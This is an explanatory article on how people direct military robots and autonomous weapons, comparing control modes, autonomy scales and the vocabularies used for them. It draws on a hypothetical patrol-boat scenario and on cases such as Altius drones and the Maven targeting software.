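# Human-Controlled, Human-Supervised and Human-Instructed Military Robots

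## Three ways for a person to direct a military robot

Military robots are uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles that armed forces use to keep watch, carry supplies, deal with explosives and sometimes attack. Some can do almost nothing without an operator, while others can travel, search and fire with nobody at the controls. A person can direct a robot in three ways. In human-controlled operation, the person operates the robot or approves its actions one by one. In human-supervised operation, the robot acts while the person stands ready to stop it. In human-instructed operation, the person gives the robot orders in advance and leaves it to carry them out.

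No armed force uses exactly these names, and the official vocabularies also differ from one another. Squadron Leader Robert Vine (2020) concluded that no source on the terminology was authoritative, despite continuing work on standards in NATO and elsewhere. He was writing in *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, the Australian Defence Force's plan for such machines.

The length of a job affects which of the three methods is practical. The operator of a bomb disposal robot stands a safe distance away and controls everything it does in real time, which is tiring but possible because the job is relatively short. The Wave Glider, an ocean-monitoring craft that Vine gives as an example of what is coming, draws its power from the waves and the sun and can watch a stretch of sea for up to 12 months, which is too long for an operator to control it continuously.

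### The loop and the person's place in it

A robot that responds to its surroundings runs in a loop. Its sensors take measurements, its software interprets them and selects an action, its motors or weapons carry out the action, and its sensors measure the result. Military writers call the four stages observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), one way to gauge a machine's autonomy is by how much it depends on people during this loop.

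In human-controlled operation, the operator either decides what to do and moves the controls, or approves an action proposed by the software before it happens. Hobbs and Li (2023), writing from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, state in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the machine takes no action without a human's approval. They think this suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs enough time to understand the system's state and weigh the recommendation.

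In human-supervised operation, the machine acts on its decisions without waiting for a person. The supervisor receives reports on what it is doing and can redirect or stop it. Hobbs and Li recommend this where people may decide too slowly and where not every decision needs approval.

In human-instructed operation, a person directs the robot mainly by writing a mission order before the mission starts. The order sets the goal, the area, the time limits, what the robot may and may not do, and when it must stop. The robot then carries out the order without continuous supervision. Hobbs and Li see a use for this where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

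The modes differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A human-controlled robot stops, while a human-supervised one continues. A human-instructed robot also continues, but the person is not expected to respond.

### An unknown vessel in the strait

Suppose a navy sends six uncrewed boats to patrol a strait for ten days, a total of 1,440 boat-hours. Each boat carries radar, cameras, a loudspeaker and a machine gun, and has a satellite link to a control room ashore. On the fourth night, one boat's radar detects a vessel six nautical miles away that is transmitting no identity and heading straight for the boat at 20 knots. The boat is holding its position, so the vessel will reach it in 18 minutes.

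If the boat is human-controlled, the contact appears on an operator's screen and she decides what to do. She may steer the boat towards the vessel, point the camera and speak through the loudspeaker herself. Or the boat's computer may plot and display a course to meet the vessel, which the boat follows only after she presses a button to approve it. She must also approve the hail and any gunfire, burst by burst. If she has left the room, the boat holds its position and does nothing about the approaching vessel.

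If the boat is human-supervised, the software labels the contact as unknown, turns the boat, points the camera and starts hailing at two miles. The operator sees each step as it happens. She might press stop because she recognises a local fishing boat with a broken transmitter, or do nothing because she sees nothing wrong. At 20 knots the last two miles take six minutes, and if she is out of the room for that time, the boat does whatever its program permits.

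If the robot boat is human-instructed, a planner made the important decisions more than three days ago, before the boats sailed. The planner's instructions were to approach any unidentified vessel but stay a mile away, hail it three times, photograph it, send a report and not fire. The robot boat follows these instructions in the dark, and its report waits in a queue until someone reads it in the morning. The planner did not consider vessels in distress, so even if the fishing boat's crew are heading for the nearest light because their engine is on fire, the robot boat will follow the same instructions and then resume its patrol.

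An observer on the water might be unable to tell human-supervised from human-instructed operation, since the same software could be steering the boat either way. Supervision requires someone ashore who is watching, has a working link and has enough time to use it. If any of these is missing, a boat officially classed as supervised is in practice human-instructed. Firlej and Taeihagh raise the same difficulty with a hypothetical weapon that selects its own target and leaves its operator a very short time to veto the attack. They ask whether such a weapon is under human control, and they do not think the question is purely technical.

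### The mode belongs to the function

So far the boat has been in one mode at a time, which simplifies the explanation but doesn't match real practice. A mission consists of functions such as navigating, searching, identifying a target and firing, and a commander can delegate each to a different degree. On the strait, the navy might well let the boats navigate by themselves under orders given before departure, have an operator monitor how the software labels contacts, and require a person to approve every shot. Such a boat is human-instructed in navigation, human-supervised in labelling contacts and human-controlled in firing. Calling it "autonomous" or "not autonomous" therefore tells a listener very little unless the speaker specifies the function.

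Existing weapons combine autonomous and non-autonomous functions. Firlej and Taeihagh list four functions for a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and the trigger. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and in some cases navigates by itself, but a person does the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, uses motion detectors to pick out targets without help, but its navigation, mobility and trigger are not autonomous.

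Vine describes an imaginary military aircraft in more detail. A person supervises the flight controls during take-off and landing. Once the mission begins, the aircraft receives goals and chooses where in the area to fly. Its sensors label what they detect by comparing it with a stored intelligence database, and an operator can correct a wrong label. The system also learns from new target data. Because an uncorrected error could spoil later labels, the aircraft restricts its learning whenever it loses contact with the operator. The weapons get ready to fire, but a person must confirm the attack after a check that the rules of engagement have been met. If the link fails at that point, the aircraft does not attack.

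The flight controls in this example change mode during a sortie, from supervision at take-off to something close to instruction once the aircraft is on its mission. The mode therefore describes how a person directs one function at a particular time and in a particular use, and the vehicle as a whole may not have a single mode.

However, a person's tasks cannot be fully separated from the software's. The officer who approves a shot from one of the patrol boats sees only the contacts that the search software reported, with the labels that the identification software gave them. She has full control of the trigger, but if the software mislabels a fishing boat, she may approve an attack on it. The error would then come from a function that someone delegated because it seemed harmless.

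### Matching the vocabularies

Most discussions describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The US categories come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy directive for weapons that work partly or wholly by themselves. Vine's concept has four positions because it separates operating a machine by hand from approving what it does. The table shows the nearest equivalents.

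| Mode | Loop term | US category | Australian position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-controlled**: a person operates the machine or approves each action of a given kind | In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Full human control, or human in the loop |
| **Human-supervised**: the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Human on the loop |
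| **Human-instructed**: a person sets the goal and limits in advance | Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision | Human starts the loop |

The entries in each row match only roughly, and most of the mismatch is in the US column. The American categories concern only the selection and engagement of targets (engaging a target means using a weapon against it). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ..." Operator-supervised systems are a subset of these in which an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The second and third rows are therefore not opposites in the US column.

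A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An officer on the strait who picks out the flotilla that left harbour at dusk has selected a specific group, but if she tells the boats to attack any fast boat of a certain model, she has named a type of target, which the definition excludes. The category also covers "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further help, provided that crews use them in a way that maximises the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. The targeting of such a missile is human-controlled, and its flight is human-instructed. An operator who changes her mind after launch may have no way to stop or redirect it.

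The US column excludes many machines because the directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, mines or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Without their machine guns, the six patrol boats would fall outside the US definitions, but the other three columns would still apply to them. These definitions are separate from US policy's requirements for human judgement. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the wording of the definitions may change.

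The Australian column fits better, though Vine defines "in the loop" more loosely than Hobbs and Li, whose rule requires approval for every action. For Vine, a human is in the loop when the machine does some things independently but needs a person for the functions that complete its task. A boat that navigates, searches and aims by itself and then waits for permission to fire counts as human-in-the-loop under Vine's definition, but only its gun does under the stricter rule.

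### What a machine can do and what its users let it do

The four positions form the control axis of a diagram in Vine's concept. The other axis is technical and shows how much the machine can work out for itself. Remotely operated systems are at the bottom and can do little without their operator. Automatic systems come next and follow fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same response. Above them are systems Vine calls "autonomic", which reason about how to perform a task within guidelines that people have set, and respond probabilistically. Autonomous systems are at the top. They receive a goal and determine for themselves which tasks will achieve it. Vine doubted in 2020 that a full example existed, and offered the game-playing program AlphaZero as the closest.

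Why two axes? Because cleverness and freedom from supervision can come apart. Some air defence systems have a self-defence mode in which they fire at anything that meets a preset list of criteria unless an operator overrides them. They are on the loop, and technically they are only automatic. Vine places the mine in the same technical row. A mine is about as simple as a weapon can be, and nobody supervises it once it is in the ground or the water. The opposite combination, a highly capable machine on a short lead, is just as possible. (Vine presents the placing of these examples as a personal opinion.)

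The axes are not wholly independent, because a robot's technical level limits how it can be controlled. A robot that can do nothing without a joystick cannot run under supervision, let alone under orders. Within these limits, Vine expects commanders to choose the level of control for each operation by weighing what the system can do against the risk of using it.

The Altius drones, which soldiers already handle, show the gap between the axes. The US company Anduril makes them in several versions. Some carry sensors, while the 600M and 700M are loitering munitions, which carry warheads, circle while they look for a target and then dive into it. When Anduril announced the armed versions in 2022, it said that Altius had demonstrated target recognition and "autonomous coordinated strike", according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. Just Security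 goes further, describing Altius as able to execute the entire mission cycle by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon by some measures.

The reported practice is more restrained. Just Security relays a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that, once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) reports a consistent account from Anduril, in which the company's Lattice software runs the mission, a person orders the strike, and the software on board then manages the final attack. At a 2023 demonstration called EDGE 23, one soldier sent out two drones, an Altius-600 with sensors and an armed 600M, to search for signals of interest. When they had identified a surface-to-air missile site, the soldier designated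 it as hostile and authorised the 600M to strike. Without a further order, the software then reassigned the other drone to inspect the damage.

Little more than a software setting may prevent the drone from firing without human approval. *Sneak Peek*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a demonstration of Lattice with simulated combat aircraft. Mission planners could draw a boundary for the drones to patrol, choose among ready-made behaviours and formations, and require the drones to ask permission before engaging. The software asked for permission, and an engineer answered by voice. If the armed Altius works the same way, its owners could switch it from human-controlled to human-supervised firing by changing the mission plan, without new engineering. An outsider could not tell which mode they use by inspecting the drone.

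The outsider would not learn it from the company's vocabulary either. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed Altius as having an "operator on the loop", while The War Zone reports that the company praised the same family's "man-in-the-loop" targeting. Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* quotes an Anduril representative promising that the company's uncrewed fighter would have "a human on the loop aspect" so that a person could make the final decisions on which targets to engage, which most writers would call *in* the loop. It is safer to classify a machine by what it does when nobody responds to it than by these terms.

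The evidence for both the capability and the restraint in this case comes largely from what Anduril has said about its own product. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) reported a run of bad news about crashing drones, failing undersea vehicles and mishaps in testing, so the drones may be able to do less alone than the publicity suggests. The weapon does exist. *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026) reported that a US soldier operated an Altius-700M during the exercise African Lion 26, and that the army was then planning to launch one from a Black Hawk helicopter.

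### Where supervisory control comes from

The idea that a person could watch a machine and correct it without controlling its every movement is older than the loop terms, and it began with the problem of working at a distance. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Thomas Sheridan traces it back to the mechanical arms that Goertz built at Argonne National Laboratory around 1945, which let an operator outside a sealed cell handle radioactive material inside it. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkage, and television replaced the window into the cell, so the operator could work from any distance.

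Controlling a robot from far away introduces a delay. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, and an operator steering with that delay will overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Operators at the time avoided this by making a small move, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving again, which worked but was very slow. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the far end that could make limited decisions, and having people supervise it from a distance. The computer could then respond at once to what its sensors detected, and the delay would affect only the supervisor's instructions. Sheridan later pointed out that the arrangement helped even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant operator when it is about to hit something or drop what it is holding.

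The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with a human supervisor and subordinate. The person tells the computer the goals, constraints and plans, and what to do if things go wrong. The computer reports its progress and any difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. Sheridan added that one command station could supervise many such robots, which is the hope behind sending out six boats controlled from one room.

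Supervisory control in this sense is broader than human-supervised operation, since the person may check on the robot only occasionally. Fong quotes Sheridan's 1995 definition of a machine that acts as a robot "for short periods" while a human monitors it and reprograms it from time to time. A short period might be seconds on the Moon or a whole night on a ten-day patrol, and a supervisor who is away all night is hard to distinguish from someone who wrote an order and left the robot to carry it out. Sheridan was already considering how finely to divide the range between joystick control and written orders in the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines the operator's role at different degrees of automation, and its list of ten levels became the model for many later numbered scales.

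## Scales of autonomy and the dispute over a single spectrum

Human-controlled, human-supervised and human-instructed operation seem to fall on a single scale, from machines that can do nothing alone to machines that need no human. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to divide this scale into finer levels so that buyers can specify how much to delegate and testers can compare machines. Critics doubt that autonomy varies along a single scale.

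### Ten levels, from advice to silence

Sheridan and Verplank devised their ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Each level is a way for a person and a computer to share a single decision. The table applies the levels to choosing a course for a patrol boat to meet the unknown vessel its radar has detected.

| Level | What the computer does | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | The operator works out a course and enters it |
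| 2 | Lists the options | The screen shows several possible courses |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | The screen highlights a course, which she may ignore |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The screen shows one course, and she steers it or does not |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves | The boat turns after she presses a button |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person time to stop it | The boat announces the turn and makes it unless she objects |
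| 7 | Acts and always reports what it did | The boat turns and then informs her |
| 8 | Acts and reports only if asked | The boat turns, and she can look it up in the log |
| 9 | Acts and reports only if it judges that the person should know | The boat turns, and its software decides whether to send a message |
| 10 | Decides whether to act at all, and whether to report | The software decides whether the vessel deserves a visit and whether she hears about it |

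At level 5 the boat acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action. If she has left the room, the boat therefore stays where it is at level 5 but goes at level 6. At level 7 it acts without waiting for a veto and only notifies her. Human-controlled operation therefore covers levels 1 to 5, and human-supervised operation starts at level 6, but where supervision ends depends on the action. A turn takes a while and can be reversed, so an operator notified at level 7 can still call the boat back, but she can't stop a burst of gunfire that is over before she has read the message.

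Level 6 also leaves unclear how long the person has to stop the action. In Sheridan and Verplank's list, the computer informed the person in plenty of time to do so. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* and gave the person only a restricted time for a veto, which could mean six minutes or six seconds.

The scale works well for a single decision but badly for the patrol boat as a whole. Suppose again that only its gun needs approval. Navigation is at level 8 if the operator can look up course changes in a log. Labelling is at level 7 because the software assigns each label and then shows it on her screen. Firing is at level 5. The average is 6.7, which rounds to 7, but a boat at level 7 would fire without approval and report afterwards, which the navy has ruled out. The highest score, 8, would also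 leave out the restriction on the gun, and the lowest, 5, would wrongly imply that the operator approves every course change.

### Four ratings for each task

A single number can leave out a lot, even for one decision. The gun is at level 5 whether the approving officer has studied the camera picture herself or has seen only the word "hostile" beside a dot. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The four functions correspond roughly to observe, orient, decide and act. Every task involves all four, so navigating and firing each get their own ratings.

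For the boat's gun, gathering information is almost fully automatic, because the radar and cameras search without help. Analysis is also highly automatic, although the operator can correct a label. Choosing a target is much less automatic, and it is the only one of the four stages that depends on the officer, who must approve the target the software proposes. Carrying out the decision is automatic, because the gun aims and fires by itself once it has permission.

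The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Its main criteria are the operator's workload, her grasp of the situation, her readiness to trust the machine too much, and the skills she may lose. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary. Parasuraman and colleagues put the effects on people first because automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add coordination work. For example, automatic search spares the operator from watching a radar screen, but she then has to judge when to believe the system's labels.

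It is less clear whether the model predicts how crews behave. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and called the gap between prediction and real life frustrating. They wanted fewer studies in constrained, artificial settings and more on the problems of real workplaces. The four ratings are therefore more trustworthy as a description of a design than as a forecast of how well people will work with it. They also don't measure how hard the job is, so a boat crossing an empty bay could have the same ratings as one under attack in a crowded strait.

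### Independence, mission and surroundings

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scores how independent a machine is of people, how complex its mission is, and how difficult its environment is. It explains why it scores all three with the example of a washing machine, which completes its cycle without human help but which few people would call highly autonomous. From 2003, NIST brought together government laboratories, users and contractors to agree on terms and measures. The group's first customer was the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which at the time planned the largest family of robots in the Department of Defense.

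The group gradually moved away from a single number. In NIST's 2004 edition, all three factors determined a machine's level of autonomy, which a summary scale expressed as a number up to 10. By 2007, "level of autonomy" meant only human independence, and the other two scores supplied the context. The group thought one combined index was probably an oversimplification.

One can score human independence by dividing the time people spend interacting with the machine by the length of the mission. If a patrol boat is out for 240 hours and operators spend 36 of them interacting with it, the ratio is 15%, which is about level 7 in NIST's reference table. But this boat needs human approval to fire, and a machine whose decisions need approval is at about level 4 in the same table.

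Mission complexity is about 4 if each boat patrols its own line and replans only a little, and about 7 if the six boats divide the strait among themselves. The environment scores about 4 on a quiet day and about 7 when it is crowded and hostile. The group considered measuring this axis by dividing the number of moves open to a machine by the number that are correct. If a boat can choose among 36 headings, at ten-degree intervals, the result is 1 in open water, where all of them might be safe, and 9 between shoals, where only four might be. The group added a rating for how hard the correct move is to carry out, because a railway line and a tunnel through rubble would both score 1.

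On a quiet day, the boat might score 7 for independence, 4 for its mission and 4 for its surroundings, a total of 15. NIST asked whether designs with equal totals, such as 5, 5 and 5, are comparable, and left the question open. They may not be, because the same boat's total rises to 18 if it copes with a hostile night, even though its software is unchanged. Averages can also mislead, by overrating a boat that plans its patrols very well but cannot tell a trawler from an attack craft. The group noted that a machine with poor perception cannot support complex behaviour, so the lower of its perception and behaviour scores should count.

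The ratio of human time has another weakness, which matters more for a weapon. If no boat fires during the ten days, a boat that must ask before firing and one that is free to fire could have the same ratio. The group's vocabulary does not distinguish them either. In NIST's 2008 terminology, "human-supervised" describes people who monitor a machine and interact with it mainly at the level of the whole mission, but the definition does not specify whether the machine waits for them.

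### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The board advises the Secretary of Defense. Its task force had reviewed many of the studies of levels that the department had funded and concluded that they did little to help designers and could do harm.

The task force attributed part of the problem to planners misreading Sheridan. He had offered terms for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, but planners treated them as stages of development, with each vehicle at one level and progress meaning a move to the next. A machine can be at several levels at once, as the patrol boat is. Aiming for the next level also makes a programme concentrate on what the computer can do, when what matters is how well the people and the computer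 do the job together. The task force blamed this for brittle designs, which work in the conditions their builders expected but need extra staff in all others.

It proposed that designers examine a system from three perspectives instead of using levels. The "cognitive echelon" view covers everyone who uses the automation. In the strait, an operator handles one boat's movements and sensors, a team leader plans for all six, and a commander judges the situation and what to do if it changes. Designers should assign each of these mental tasks to a person, a computer or both. The ten levels, when applied to a boat, tend to describe only the operator's tasks.

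In the mission timeline view, the assignment can change between departure, patrol and return. The task force found that most effort had gone into the routine parts of a mission, such as following a planned route, although automation could also help when the plan has to change.

The remaining view consists of five trade-offs:

- performing as well as possible in expected conditions, or coping with surprises;
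- following a plan efficiently, or checking thoroughly that it still fits;
- concentrating control in one place, or distributing it;
- seeing the local detail, or the whole area;
- serving short-term goals, or long-term ones.

Ordering the patrol boat to stay a mile away, hail three times and send a report is efficient, but the order fails when the approaching vessel is on fire, because nothing on board checks whether the plan still makes sense.

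The task force drew its examples largely from the Predator, an American surveillance and attack drone. They included figures that would not appear in a score for the aircraft's autonomy. The growth in the data the Predator collected required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Letting the aircraft take off and land by itself could have saved 30% of its operating costs. It was not unusual for 170 people to support a single drone patrol.

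This is a better guide for a designer than any of the scales, but it produces a list of questions instead of a score. A navy cannot use it to rank two boats or to write a limit into a contract, and the task force offered it only as a starting point. The task force also stretches the word "supervise" by insisting that people supervise every system to some degree. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO collection, similarly treat autonomy as a capability within an arrangement of organisations, policies and human control, and hold that truly autonomous systems do not exist. But if everyone ashore is asleep, nobody is supervising the patrol boats in the sense that would help the fishing crew, even though somebody ordered the boats to sea.

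### Is there a loop to be in?

The simpler scale of "in", "on" and "out of" the loop remained in use despite official advice against levels. Jeffrey Caton's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the U.S. Army War College, uses it as a spectrum from controlled through supervised to fully autonomous operation. Caton knew the objections, and described autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator. He let his categories overlap because parts of one weapon may work in different modes. Used with this care, the loop terms are shorthand for who must act before the weapon uses force.

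Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the shorthand does more harm than good in most discussions of AI because it mixes two ideas. Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, normally without her needing to act, while in a control loop somebody or something makes a decision that changes what the machine does. The phrase also suggests that the person sees everything. A supplier can exploit the confusion by promising control and providing only information. Their title compares this practice with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how clean its products are.

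They also object to the loop metaphor, which they trace to Sheridan's diagrams of remote-controlled machines. In those diagrams, information goes from the sensors to the person, and instructions go back to the motors. Software that helps a hospital decide which patients are most urgent has no such loop, because its information comes from many places and the decision does not normally return to them. They find a loop only in AI systems that learn from repeated human corrections, and such learning is not designed to provide oversight.

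This second objection is weak when applied to robots. Wilson and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's diagram as an example of a *real* human-in-the-loop system, and a patrol boat that an operator steers by camera works that way. The objection would apply better to software that compiles lists of targets from intercepted calls, photographs and informants' reports.

The complaint about oversight is stronger. "On the loop" does not specify whether the operator is in the room, what she can see or how long she has, and Anduril's representative applied it to a person who makes the final decision. Adding a person also does not guarantee a better result. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions.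 These findings matter more because people often treat "human in the loop" as a safeguard required by US policy, although the policy does not require it.

The literal and shorthand meanings of "human in the loop" can differ, as a homing missile shows. The missile contains a loop: its seeker measures where the target is, its computer works out a correction, its fins move, and the seeker measures again. No person is in that loop. Yet in the shorthand, a missile whose crew picked the target has a human in the loop, because somebody had to choose the target before launch. The shorthand correctly indicates that a person selected the target, but it may badly mislead readers who take it to mean that someone is watching the flight, ready to call it off.

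With a mine the difficulty is different. A simple mine detects a footstep or a hull and explodes, and it never measures the result, so there is no loop for a human to be out of. The shorthand still gives the right answer, since nobody has to act before the explosion except the victim. But it puts the mine in the same class as a boat that can navigate, hail and report for ten days. The ALFUS scores would separate them, because a mine is near the top for human independence and near the bottom for mission complexity. (They could not be applied to the missile, since NIST does not count missiles as unmanned systems, though it does include "unattended munitions".)

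The missile and the mine also differ in how long before the strike a person last made a decision. The missile crew may have chosen their target a minute before impact, while the person who laid the mine may have left months earlier without knowing who would come past. Neither the loop terms nor the ten levels capture this difference. The shorthand is therefore reliable only for describing a single function, and only for showing who must act before force is used. Even then, "a person must approve each burst" is hardly longer than "human in the loop", and it makes clear that the gun will not fire without approval.

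## Human-controlled systems: remote operation and approval of each action

"Human-controlled" covers two different arrangements, remote operation, in which a person steers the machine continuously, and approval of each action the machine proposes. A navy could use either on its patrol boats and truthfully claim that nothing happens without a human. But remote operation goes wrong mostly when the link between person and machine is bad, while approval can go wrong even over a perfect link, because the person approving may agree to something they haven't checked.

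### Steering from a distance

Suppose an operator ashore takes control of one of the six boats. The boat's camera films the water ahead, and its computer compresses the video and sends it to her screen by satellite. When she moves a stick, her console converts the movement into rudder and throttle settings and sends them back by satellite. The next few images show her whether the boat has turned. She has to keep watching and steering for as long as the boat is moving. If her commands stop arriving, the boat can cut its engine and drift. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its programmers have to choose in advance whether it will circle, return home or land.

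Every picture she sees is slightly old. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal needs roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down. The picture and her command each make that trip, which takes about half a second in total, and compressing and displaying the video might add another half second. In that second, a boat doing 20 knots covers about ten metres. If a floating log comes into view nine metres ahead, the boat will hit it before any command to turn can arrive, however fast she reacts. The move-and-wait method of the early remote arms is little help, because a boat in a swell keeps moving while she waits.

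She also sees much less than a sailor on deck would. A camera with a 30-degree view shows one twelfth of the horizon. At one nautical mile, it covers a strip about 990 metres wide. If her screen is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers half a metre, and a man standing in the approaching vessel is one pixel wide. If she zooms in to 3 degrees, he is ten pixels wide, and she may just be able to tell that he is holding something long. But the strip shrinks to 97 metres, so a second vessel could approach from one side without her noticing.

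A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the robot's receiver uses, so the receiver can no longer pick out the operator's commands. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal reaches the drone 400 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce this advantage, but the drone still has the most trouble near a defended target, in the last seconds of an attack. The operator's receiver is far from the jammer, so she may still receive video for a while after the drone stops responding to her commands.

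Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. The alternative is to let the drone finish the attack by itself if it loses its signal. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its flight path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own computer vision, and detonate on impact. The account describes these capabilities but does not give the number of drones that lost contact and finished alone. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, worked similarly. An operator flew the weapon until its final dive, and it could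 pursue the selected target even if the link failed.

For the last part of its flight, such a drone is human-instructed, like a homing missile. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies for 18 seconds without its operator. This matters little if the target is a parked bomber, which stays where it is and looks like nothing else on the airfield. It matters more if the target is a lorry on a road, since a bus could pull up beside it in 18 seconds and the operator could no longer call off the attack. (There is also a dispute about how precisely an operator must choose before a target counts as selected.)

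The software isn't yet good enough to replace the pilot in most conditions. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which drew on interviews with the Pentagon, Ukrainian forces and industry, concluded in August that drones still needed significant pilot involvement.

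### When the machine proposes

Requiring approval for each action avoids most of these problems. The boat's software combines the radar track with the camera picture, labels the vessel and picks a response. It then sends the officer a short message, perhaps with the label, a still image and the proposed action. She presses approve or reject. If she does neither, the proposal lapses and the gun does not fire. A one-second delay hardly matters, and the message is small enough to send over a poor link. Each approval needs an expiry time, or permission to fire on a vessel heading for the boat could arrive after the vessel has turned away.

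The drawback of approving each action is that the officer sees only what the software has selected for her. A remote operator can turn the camera to look at smoke on the left, but an approving officer may never learn about the smoke unless the designers have given her a way to ask for more information.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, is the best-known system of this kind, although it does not direct robots. It helps staff find targets and plan strikes. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the software detects people, vehicles and equipment in video, images, radar and radio signals, marks their locations, and classifies them as friendly, enemy or civilian. It can then nominate targets and recommend a weapon for each, taking into account which munitions suit the target, how long an aircraft would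 need to get there and where friendly troops are.

A small staff can get through a lot of work this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The head of the US agency responsible for satellite imagery said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. One person approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, and 20 people sharing them equally would have 72 seconds for each. The rate of 1,000 an hour is the software's maximum, and nobody has shown that any staff tried to approve targets that fast.

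### Forty-five seconds

Even a lower rate of proposals is hard to check. Suppose one officer must approve every course change, hail and burst of fire for all six boats, and a busy evening in the strait produces 80 proposals an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If she needs 20 seconds to open the camera clip and the radar track, she has 25 seconds to look at them and decide. She may also want to compare the label with an independent source, such as the harbour's list of fishing vessels. If that takes another 20 seconds, she has five seconds left to look at the clip and track and decide.

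Her position is worse than the average suggests, because proposals come in bursts. If five arrive together and she spends 45 seconds on each, the fifth waits three minutes before she opens it, and a vessel doing 20 knots covers a nautical mile in that time. The table shows how many officers the navy would need if it wanted them to spend longer on each proposal.

| Time for each proposal | Proposals one officer can handle in an hour | Officers needed for 80 an hour |
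|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 80 | 1 |
| 90 seconds | 40 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 14 |

Reducing the number of proposals would be cheaper than hiring 13 more officers. Most of the 80 would be harmless course changes, but a request to open fire would arrive in the same queue, with the same button. If the boats could navigate under standing orders and had to ask only before hailing or firing, she would receive perhaps four proposals an hour and have 15 minutes for each. Letting the boats navigate more freely can therefore improve a person's control of the gun, though she would still depend on the software's labels.

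Livingstone relays Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. At 60%, 32 of the 80 proposals would rest on a wrong label. Those figures are old, and the software has improved quickly. But more accurate software creates another problem, because a person who has approved 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to open the evidence for the next one.

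### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act when they should because the machine raised no alarm.

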